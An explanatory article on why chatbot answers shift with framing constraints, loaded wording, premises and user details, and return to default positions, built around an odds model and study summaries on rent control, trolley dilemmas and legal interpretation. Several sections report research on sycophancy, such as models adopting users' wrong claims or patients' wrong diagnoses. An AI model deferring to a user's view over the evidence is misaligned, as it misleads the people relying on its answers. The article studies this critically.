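# How framing constraints change chatbot answers, and why the answers return to consensus positions

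## How a chatbot's answer depends on what it is told

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers written questions using a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from enormous amounts of text which words tend to follow which. Its answer depends on the question and everything else the model reads with it. Someone who asks about a public policy and adds "use only economic theory" may get a different verdict when they ask again the next day without that instruction. The second verdict is often closer to the majority view among experts or in published writing. Users who notice this tend to describe the chatbot as "drifting back" to the mainstream. That phrase covers several different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model produces a reply.

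### From text to reply

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens, called the context, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies typically contain 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that the model outputs all of these probabilities rather than a single next word, and that a further step picks one token. The program then adds that token to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that means "stop".

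OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The choice depends partly on chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token. At higher settings it draws at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gives 1 as the default in commercial chatbots, so ordinary users get answers that are partly random. Early draws also affect later ones. If the first word of a reply happens to be "Yes", the program chooses every later word from a context that contains "Yes".

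Even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to turn off randomness, a chatbot can give different replies to the same request. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this varying load as the main reason the replies differ.

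It therefore makes sense to describe a chatbot's answer with a percentage. If someone asks the same question in a hundred fresh conversations and 80 of the replies are "no", then "no" is the usual answer, but one user in five will get a different reply even though they asked the same question.

### What a new conversation inherits

Chatting with a model does not change its weights, as the programmer Simon Willison explained in 2024, although companies may use stored chats to train later models. The model itself also keeps no record between exchanges. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) lists the model's inputs as the current message, the conversation so far, and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions at the start of the context, usually supplied by the company running the chatbot. A chatbot seems to remember the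 beginning of a conversation because the program sends the earlier turns back to the model with each new message.

So a constraint that a user typed on Monday can reach a new conversation on Tuesday only through the product, not through the model. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what ChatGPT may draw on in a new chat: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the list of sources under a reply may leave out some of what shaped that reply. A user who once asked ChatGPT to reason like an economist could still be getting answers shaped by that request after forgetting about it.

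Users can open a temporary chat to avoid personalized answers, but ChatGPT offers two versions. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, only the one marked Unpersonalized leaves out memory, custom instructions and plugins, though the company may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety purposes. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual Claude users. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, this memory excludes politics and religious beliefs unless the user opts in. That removes some of the most likely sources of slant in policy answers, but many others remain, such as the user's job.

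### Training, in outline

The model behind a chatbot is trained in several stages. The first produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on example requests with suitable replies. In preference training, people or automated judges compare or score replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The resulting weights determine what the chatbot tends to answer when the context provides little other guidance, and each stage helps make that answer a mainstream one.

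### One question, asked three ways

Take the question of whether a city should adopt rent control, meaning a legal limit on how far landlords may raise rents. Asked in those plain words, in a fresh conversation with no restriction, it gets the model's default answer. Suppose that this is usually "no", with some qualifications. That would be a mainstream answer among economists, at least on some versions of the policy. When the Biden administration proposed capping rent rises by corporate landlords at 5% a year, the Clark Center polled its panel of US economists, and Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* counted the result among the issues on which economic opinion is "mostly settled". The panel did not like the idea. (Others see more disagreement: The Regulatory Review's *What to Do When the Rent is Too High?* describes economists as divided.)

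Now the user adds "use only price theory", the part of economics that explains behaviour through prices, supply and demand. This leaves the chatbot mostly with the arguments that The Regulatory Review attributes to critics of the policy. They argue that landlords convert flats to condominiums for sale, spend less on upkeep and become choosier about new tenants, while existing tenants stay in flats that no longer suit them. The chatbot will probably give a firmer "no" than it does by default, without the qualifications.

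If the user instead writes "answer as a tenants' lawyer", the chatbot emphasizes different considerations, and the answer probably becomes "yes". Climate and Community Institute's *National Rent Control* (2026), an advocacy document, bases its case for rent control on slower rent rises and on existing tenants being able to afford to stay in their homes. A tenants' lawyer could add the California research described in Rutgers' *Some Studies Challenge Long-Held Views on Rent Control*, which found that rent regulation does not significantly reduce new construction, particularly when the rules are carefully designed.

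Both additions are constraints, which are restrictions that the user imposes on purpose. A constraint is one kind of frame, and a frame is any feature of a request that can change the answer while the underlying question stays the same. Many frames are accidental, such as the wording of "Should our city finally protect its renters?" or a passing remark that the user owns six flats. In this example, price theory pushes the answer further in the direction it already leaned, so a constraint need not move an answer away from the mainstream.

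### A picture in odds

One useful way to think about how far a constraint should move an answer is to treat the context as evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A model given the text "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it on that exercise. They argue that a model learns during training to infer what kind of document it is reading, because this helps it predict the rest. The examples in the prompt make one kind of document (here, short biographies that give nationalities) far more probable than the others, which makes "Polish" the likely continuation. They proved that this happens under certain conditions in a simplified setting with artificial text, and small networks trained on such text showed the same behaviour.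 Chatbots work in a much less controlled setting, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, brought the idea closer to real assistants. They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular character would, a narcissist or a moral nihilist for example. Then they measured how probable an in-character answer to the next question had become. The probability rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. A curve of that shape is what one would expect if each example adds something to the logarithm of the odds. Leaving out the part of the study that altered the model's internal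 activity directly, their formula is

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting point before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes each further one count for less. The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the idea comes down to one line:

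new odds = default odds × weight of the context

"Weight" here means a multiplier on the odds, not a weight inside the model. Odds are the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. In this invented example, the mainstream "no" on rent control has a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The lawyer constraint divides those odds by 16, which makes them 1 to 4. The probability of "no" falls to 20%, and most replies now favour rent control. When the constraint is removed, the probability of "no" returns to 80%.

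| Context (invented multipliers) | If the default "no" is at 80% | If the default "no" is at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question (× 1) | 4 to 1, or 80% | 99 to 1, or 99% |
| Tenants' lawyer (÷ 16) | 1 to 4, or 20% | about 6 to 1, or 86% |
| Price theory only (× 4) | 16 to 1, or 94% | 396 to 1, or 99.7% |

The right-hand column shows why odds are useful here. The same constraint reverses a moderately firm default but barely changes a very firm one. It shifts the odds equally in both cases, but a user who sees the answer flip on one question and hold on another might conclude that the model took the constraint seriously only once.

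Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write the equation as an exact identity, which always holds because the multiplier is defined as whatever turned the old odds into the new ones. It becomes a real claim only if the multiplier stays the same when the default changes, as the table assumes. They tested something close to this by giving nine models arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer. The models gave their own earlier leanings too little weight, between 0.20 and 0.65 of what the rule requires on the logarithmic scale. At a weight of 0.5, a default of 4 to 1 would enter the calculation as only 2 to 1, and the lawyer constraint would push the mainstream answer down to 11% instead of 20%. Arithmetic with a suggested answer is very different from a question about rent control, so the figure itself may not carry over, but the result suggests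 that the table overstates how well firm defaults resist constraints.

The multiplier also depends on the model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses and found a roughly threefold difference between models, on the logarithmic scale, in how far the same evidence moved them. The wording of the question matters too, and a model can follow an instruction fully under one wording but only partly under another. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models to assume a certain probability of heads for a coin, then showed them 16 new tosses. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, no model moved away from the assumption. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which should get the same answer, four models did.

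A more basic limit is that a good fit between the equation and a model's behaviour does not show that the network performs this calculation. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a network might carry it out. They tested three small models, only on choices between two alternatives, and varied the number of worked examples, so applying the formula to a one-sentence instruction is an extrapolation. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) adds that language models fail tests for exact Bayesian reasoning, though they can stay close to it on average. For example, the order of the examples affects their predictions when it shouldn't. The equation is useful for tracking the direction and rough strength of each influence on an answer, but not for predicting a particular reply.

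### Three things called "drifting back"

With the odds in hand, the different situations behind the phrase come apart easily.

The simplest case is a fresh conversation. A user who asked for a tenants' lawyer's answer yesterday opens a new chat today and gets the usual "no". Unless stored memory or a custom instruction carried the constraint over, its multiplier does not apply in the new chat, so the odds are at their starting value of 4 to 1 without any drift or reconsideration by the model.

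A constraint can also weaken even though the user hasn't withdrawn it and the instruction is still in the context. Over twenty turns, the replies sound less and less like those of a lawyer for tenants. In the invented numbers, the constraint that once divided the odds by 16 now divides them by 4, which puts the answer at 50%. This gradual change within one conversation is drift in the proper sense.

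Finally, the user may lift the constraint partway through the conversation by saying, "Forget the lawyer. Should the city do it?" The context still holds the original instruction and every answer written under it, with the withdrawal added at the end. For the answer to return to 80%, the withdrawal has to multiply the odds by the full 16. If it multiplies them by only 8, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. The shortfall is residue, the part of a constraint's effect that remains after the constraint is withdrawn.

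## How wording, premises and user details move an answer

A user who types "answer as a tenants' lawyer" expects the instruction to change the answer. Mentioning a job or borrowing a phrase from the news can also change which answers are likely, though users usually don't expect it to.

A user might ask "Should our city adopt rent control?" in one conversation and "Would rent control be a good idea for our city?" in another. Neither wording favours a side, so any difference between the answers is random variation. Over many such pairs, the changes should go both ways and roughly cancel out. "Should our city finally protect its renters?" implies a "yes". If questions like that one move answers toward "yes" much more often than toward "no", the wording has caused a directional shift. The user could also add "I've campaigned for rent control for years" before the plain question. A model that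 moves toward "yes" because the user appears to hold that view is sycophantic.

Real requests often mix these effects. Researchers try to separate them by changing one feature at a time and by repeating identical requests to see how often the answer changes anyway.

### Random variation between paraphrases

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models decide who was to blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the researchers deleted a sentence or changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, 7.5% of the verdicts changed. That is about the rate expected from chance, because the models contradicted themselves on 4 to 13% of the posts when they judged the same text again.

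Rewriting the whole post from a neutral point of view, while keeping the same conflict, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. The original posts were already in the first person, yet a new first-person version changed 21.3% of the verdicts, compared with 27.3% for a third-person version. So most of the effect seems to come from dropping the forum's jargon and the narrator's stance, rather than from replacing "I" with "the main person". The models also received slightly different instructions for each version, which could explain some of the effect.

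Across all the edits, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, while verdicts against the other person changed only 8.9% of the time. This fits the odds picture, in which a small edit can overturn a weak default but not a firm one.

A high rate of changed answers is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have changed under an ordinary paraphrase. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Framing Matters*. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, uses moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Without changing the facts, they reworded each case to emphasize a different value, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make one option more vivid. On average, 28.6% of decisions changed. But plain paraphrases changed about 18% in the three small models of the main test (averaging the published figures), so well over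 half of that 28.6% could be ordinary instability. The effect also varied with the type of frame. Value-laden wording changed 36 to 47% of decisions, against 18 to 22% for paraphrases of the same material, while vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did.

*FRAGILE*, a conference abstract from the same project, adds that the changes consistently followed the frame's intended direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the full paper the frame always favoured the option the model had not chosen, and with only two options any change had to go that way. The better evidence that the frames had an effect is that they changed answers more often than paraphrases did.

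### When the wording points to an answer

When a question has a known answer, it is easier to see which way the wording moves a model's response. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, medicine and finance. In one legal case, a user wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts. In the neutral version, the model picks the category from a list, and in the loaded version, it answers "Is this a consumer question?"

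On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62% of the time. When the question named the right answer, accuracy rose to between 70 and 90%. When it named a wrong one, accuracy fell in seven of the nine models and ranged from 48 to 62% across all nine. The position of the hint also mattered. Accuracy was 67 to 85%, higher than with no hint, when a misleading reason accompanied an otherwise neutral question, but dropped to between 28 and 61% when the question itself proposed the wrong answer.

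Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a case correctly. In the yes-or-no format, no model did this for any case. This is a strict test, because each case came in about 60 versions, some of them awkward ("This is not a consumer question, correct?"). A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would pass on only about 4% of cases. The average accuracy on single yes-or-no questions is more worrying, at between 52 and 61%, not far above chance. Tags such as "correct?" probably contribute. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) found that wording that seeks agreement makes many models more likely to say "yes", and that some of this tendency is already present before a model is trained as an assistant.

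A question's wording can also change the advice without suggesting an answer. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" describe the same odds. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, with the odds worded each way. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their answers differed in 32.4% of the comparisons, but only 0.63% switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one. In a follow-up test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate of changes from 34% to 7%.

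The framing effect looks much larger when a model has only two options. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, adapted a classic problem from psychology in which an outbreak threatens 600 people. One option saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the mirrored version, the first option is described as 400 people dying for certain. Across four such scenarios, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower when the options were worded as losses. The difference from Zhang and colleagues' 0.63% probably comes in large part from the answer format. A model that may not answer "uncertain" has to choose one of the options, and in half of these scenarios both have the same average outcome, so a small change in wording can decide the choice.

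Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read more before choosing. A model could open two, three or four of seven cards, which described each option's cost, timing, reliability, worst case and so on.

| Gap in safe choices between gain and loss wording (points) | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
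| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of the 18 cases, but the researchers could be statistically confident that it was under 10 points in only two of them (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two). Even these results may overstate how much the extra reading helped. Most of the facts on the cards counted against the gamble, so the cards could have pushed models toward the safe option without making them any less sensitive to the wording. The format of the request also changed between the no-card and two-card conditions.

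Unlike reasoning models, none of the six models worked through the problem in writing before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite earlier work in which reasoning models were largely immune to this kind of framing. That immunity may not extend to advice, since GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed category in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons.

### Loaded terms, loaded premises and stated politics

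People with different political views often use different words for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, POLI-SHIFT, to test whether a model's answers change with the wording. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed commercial models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions covered ten disputed topics, including climate policy and abortion, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

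To test contested terms, the researchers wrote each question twice. One version asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other uses "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". To test premises, they wrote separate statements for each side, such as one that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and another that immigration depresses wages. Models either rated a statement on a five-point scale or wrote a response of up to 50 words, which three other language models then scored on the same scale.

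Answers moved toward the side that the wording suggested. Averaged over all ten models and both formats, answers to the two opposing versions were 0.74 points apart for contested terms and 1.14 points apart for premises. The distance from a neutrally worded question is smaller. Compared with neutral questions from national election surveys, wording for the side that the researchers labelled "pro" moved answers by 0.74 points (the same number by coincidence), while wording for the other side moved them by 0.23. Contested terms moved answers more on Gaza (1.10 points) than on immigration (0.28).

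Averaging the published results for each group of models gives this picture:

| Mean distance between opposing versions (points) | Five-point rating | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms, open-weight models | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| Contested terms, closed models | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Loaded premises, open-weight models | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Loaded premises, closed models | 0.66 | 1.22 |

A half-point shift may only soften a "strongly agree", so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues counted how often a change of terms moved the answer across the neutral midpoint. This happened in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna when it gave ratings. It changed sides in 20.9% of those pairs, while the other two closed models did so in at most 0.9%. These three models differ too much to support a general claim that closed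 models are steadier.

The premise result is harder to interpret because the two sides' statements make different claims. Someone can consistently believe both that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive and that immigration lowers some wages. A model that agreed with both would still add to the measured gap, because each agreement counts toward a different side. Among the open-weight models, average ratings showed agreement with both sides' statements in about a fifth of the combinations of topic and country, and these made up 38% of the gap in ratings. In free text, the question took the premise for granted and asked how immigrants come to pay in more than they take out. A model that answers this as asked will sound favourable to immigration, whatever it would say about immigration policy. So the larger number for premises does not show that premises change a model's policy position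 more than loaded terms do. The loaded terms are not pure synonyms either, since "unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began.

The last part of the study kept the questions the same and varied the user. Each survey question followed a short biography giving the user's race, gender, age, education and political ideology, in 2,700 combinations. Answers for self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. The researchers excluded Gemini because it gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts. The other characteristics, which could hint at a user's politics, had much smaller and inconsistent effects.

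This looks like sycophancy, but a prompt that says "I am a Black man in my 40s" and goes straight on to a survey question could instead lead a model to fill in the survey as that man would. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if a user mentioned being conservative and then asked for advice on a policy.

### When a premise is also information

Some changes in the answer are reasonable. "Given that new buildings will be exempt, should our city adopt rent control?" contains a premise that favours "yes", but it also describes a policy that discourages construction less than rent control without the exemption. A model that gave the same answer with and without the exemption would be ignoring part of the question.

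Even a bare opinion can be evidence if the person who holds it is often right. In an invented case with two possible answers, the default odds are 4 to 1 for "no", and a source that is right 80% of the time says "yes". It says "yes" four times as often when "yes" is correct as when it isn't, so the odds for "no" should fall by a factor of 4, to 1 to 1. If the source is right only half the time, its opinion should change nothing. An experiment that counts every change as a failure doesn't account for how reliable the source is. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measuring sycophancy only after subtracting the change that the evidence would justify.

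Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether current models respond to evidence or to the user. They took factual questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user merely believed it. The higher the source's stated record of accuracy, the more often they followed it. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. It also made little difference whether the models expected the user or only a private grader to see their answer, which is evidence against the idea that they were trying to please the user.

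An unsupported claim still moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is mostly ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. If so, reducing sycophancy could also make models less responsive to credible evidence. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy made them less likely to follow both users and credible sources.

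In one test on the Reddit posts, the user's view had the opposite effect. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a sycophantic model should have blamed the narrator less. The models may have treated the self-defence as a sign of fault, as a human reader might.

Chatbots can become much less accurate in medical consultations when the user has a firm view and describes the facts to match. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this on 1,273 cases from a question set based on the US medical licensing exam, with another language model playing the patient. In the biased version, the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three rounds and emphasised the symptoms that fitted it, while still mentioning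 the contrary facts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points in six models, from 82% to 74% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's diagnosis, compared with the third expected by chance from three wrong options.

All six models are old by now, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, lost only about two points. The researchers also had o1-mini make the final diagnosis from consultations that the other six models had conducted with biased patients. Its accuracy was between 64 and 76%, well below the 85% it reached when it questioned the biased patients itself. Some of the lost accuracy apparently came from what the first model had asked and how it had replied. The study can't show how much of the effect came from deference to the patient's opinion and how much from the slanted description of the symptoms, because the two always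 occurred together.

### How much of this comes from the answer format

The most direct challenge to this research is that the scoring may cause some of the sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same exam questions in 12 differently worded templates. Under the usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of one small model, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions. When another language model judged the replies instead, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point, because Gemma 2 had mostly answered correctly and the usual scoring had missed this. People who checked a sample of replies found that, for 73% of the questions, the replies to the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong.

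This is a good reason to distrust older claims that a trivial change of format ruins a model's performance, but it has less bearing on loaded wording. Hua and colleagues used neutral templates and questions with known answers, so nothing in their test pushed toward a particular side. In a matched pair like the two Ukraine questions, both versions also go through the same scoring, so an error that affects both equally cannot make the answers shift with the wording.

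POLI-SHIFT also tested free-text answers, which show whether the effects depend on the rating scale. Contested terms still shifted the answers of all ten models, but nine of them shifted less than on the scale. Reversals fell by more than half, from 24.0% of pairs to 9.8% in the open-weight models and from 7.3% to 1.2% in the closed ones, so the rating scale did exaggerate the effect. Premises had a larger effect in free text, but the free-text questions invited the model to explain the premise.

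Free-text answers are difficult to score because someone has to judge what position each one takes. The shifts appeared with all three scoring models, and the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85. The reversal rate depended more on the scorer, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open-weight models. Replies may also repeat the question's wording, so a scorer could mistake "the Kiev regime" in a reply for hostility to Ukraine.

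Format can change the answer as well as how it is measured. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts on the unedited posts changed. When they sent only the post, with no instructions or list of verdicts, 55% changed. Part of the 55% reflects the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into categories, on which two human raters agreed only 66% of the time. Still, across their larger sample, the models blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to choose a verdict first, and in 9% when they could reply as they liked, usually with support and practical advice. Ordinary users ask in the second way, so the free-text results are a closer guide to the answers they get. In those results, loaded terms often shaded an answer, but in the closed models they reversed it in only about one pair in eighty.

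## How restricting the subject, method or role changes the conclusion

Even when a user restricts a question on purpose, the result can be hard to interpret, because instructions that look alike can change an answer in very different ways.

### What a constraint changes

Here are some instructions that a user could add to the question about rent control:

| Added instruction | What it restricts |
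|---|---|
| "Ignore studies of other cities" | The evidence |
| "Choose whichever policy leads to more homes in ten years" | The rule for getting from the facts to a verdict |
| "Assume that new buildings are exempt" | The facts, by stipulating a premise |
| "Consider only people who already rent here" | Whose interests count |
| "Write like a law professor" | Tone and vocabulary |

A request for a professor's tone should not change the conclusion, but any of the other constraints could reasonably reverse it. Real instructions often combine several constraints. "Answer as a tenants' lawyer" puts tenants' interests first, excludes evidence that hurts their case and adds legal vocabulary. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the user can't tell which of these caused the change. The model must also infer whether the user wants the best case a lawyer could argue or the advice a candid lawyer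 would give.

### Why two answers need not conflict

"Given price theory, the city should not adopt rent control" is a conditional claim, and removing "given price theory" makes it unconditional. A second conditional claim, "if only current tenants count, the city should adopt it", has the opposite conclusion, but both conditionals can be true, just as a flat can be the best choice on price and the worst on noise. They would conflict only if each restriction were supposed to cover everything that matters.

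The conditional claim supports the unconditional one only if nothing the constraint left out would change the answer. Price theory can't establish that premise, and it can't justify a "should" on its own. It predicts what will happen to rents, upkeep and construction, but a recommendation also requires weighing a tenant who keeps her home against someone who can't find one. A model's "no" under this instruction therefore includes an added value judgement, perhaps that gains and losses count equally whoever bears them, which may be unstated.

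If the price-theory answer predicts that construction will fall and the lawyer's answer predicts that it won't, one of them is factually wrong about that city and policy, whatever role the model was playing. Separating the predictions in two constrained answers from the verdicts helps in deciding whether the answers conflict.

The default answer also depends on choices of this kind. A plain question doesn't specify whose interests count or how much, so the model's answer has to be based on assumptions about both.

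### Ten ethical frames

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a track where it kills one. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models 27 versions of it, some of them absurd (in one, pulling the lever destroys the Mona Lisa). The system prompt told each model that it was an ethics expert and had to answer "yes" or "no" without evasion. In nine of the ten conditions, the prompt also named a philosophy to follow. The researchers compared the answers with public votes on the same dilemmas using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and increases as they differ more.

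| Frame | Lever pulled | Distance from human votes | Explanation contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 0.82 | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 0.73 | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 0.72 | 6% |
| Fairness | 67% | 0.68 | 6% |
| Default | 66% | 0.76 | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 0.77 | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 0.76 | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 0.75 | 7% |
| Lawfulness | 37% | 0.74 | 7% |
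| Family loyalty | 31% | 0.78 | 9% |

The choice of philosophy moved the average by up to 51 percentage points, and the effect could be larger on a single dilemma. Under family loyalty, 81% of answers favored saving a best friend instead of five strangers, compared with 13% under fairness.

The distance from the public's votes changed much less, probably because each philosophy moved some answers toward the majority and others away from it. Answers under five of the nine philosophies were slightly closer to the public's votes than the default answers were. By default, even the models that agreed most with the public sided with the majority on only 59% of the dilemmas. Removing a constraint therefore doesn't necessarily return the answer to the popular view on questions like these.

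These numbers are only a rough guide. Each percentage in the first column comes from 378 answers, one for each pairing of model and dilemma, so a gap as small as the one between deontology and the default could be due to chance. Pulling the lever also means different things in different dilemmas, from saving four lives to paying a million-dollar bribe to save a rich man. For the bribery dilemma, the paper's main text and appendix give different figures under the utilitarian frame. The voters were self-selected, and some may have been joking.

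Requiring a "yes" or "no" answer is also a constraint, and it applied even in the default condition. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't ask the models to judge the Reddit quarrels, 21% of replies contained no verdict, compared with 2% or less in two formats that asked for one. Some of the models' 66% therefore comes from forcing them to choose.

### Ways of reading a rule

Legal interpretation offers constraints that are closer to pure methods. A textualist follows the wording of a rule, while a purposivist follows the aim behind it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's rules for Claude. Each model first judged with no interpretive instruction, then was told to read the rule broadly, in the spirit of purposivism,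 and then narrowly, as a textualist would.

Where the broad and narrow instructions led to opposite judgments, the researchers checked which one the default judgment matched. On average, all five models leaned toward the broad reading, some more strongly than others. However, most models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly and a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity broadly. A user who drops the instruction "read this narrowly" will therefore get a reading that is not neutral but depends on the model and the rule.

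This hidden choice is probably one reason models disagree. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. He and colleagues took the five most disputed rules and tried 12 interpretive methods on each. Disagreement was at or near its highest when they named no method, although for some rules only a few methods helped. These rules had the most room for improvement, and models that agree can still all be wrong.

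A judge's whole philosophy is a looser constraint. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten recent models on 110 US Supreme Court cases with one majority opinion and one dissent. Given only the facts and the legal question, the models gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time. Always choosing the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court in only 57.3% of cases, so the researchers think the models were mostly remembering the outcome.

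The models then received a profile of an unnamed judge and had to predict that judge's answer. Based on the judge's earlier opinions, the profile rated the judge on 14 scales, such as text versus purpose and fixed versus evolving constitutional meaning. Accuracy rose from 9.1% to 40.6% for dissenting judges and fell from 90.9% to 82.9% for judges who had written the Court's opinion. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 61.7%. Because the gain was larger than the loss, the profile must have given the models some information, not just distracted them from the outcome they remembered. The benefit ranged from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

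With a dissenter's profile, the models still gave the Court's answer 59% of the time. This fits the odds picture of a firm default under a moderate constraint, but there are other possible explanations. Two textualists can disagree about a case, so a profile may not determine the answer. The models might also have recognized some judges from their profiles, even without names. And predicting what a judge would decide differs slightly from reasoning as that judge, which is what a user requests by writing "answer as a textualist judge."

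### When the reasons change but the verdict does not

Models can change the kind of reasons they give when told to. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) asked three small open models to decide practical dilemmas under either Kantian or utilitarian theory. They scored the models' reasons separately from their verdicts because both theories can lead to the same verdict. In their example, which is about lying to a friend, a Kantian objects that the lie uses the friend merely as a means, while a utilitarian decides against it because it would probably do more harm than good. Another language model scored how far each reply applied each theory, from 0 to 1. Naming a theory raised its score and lowered its rival's, and the two changes added up to between 0.75 and 1 point.

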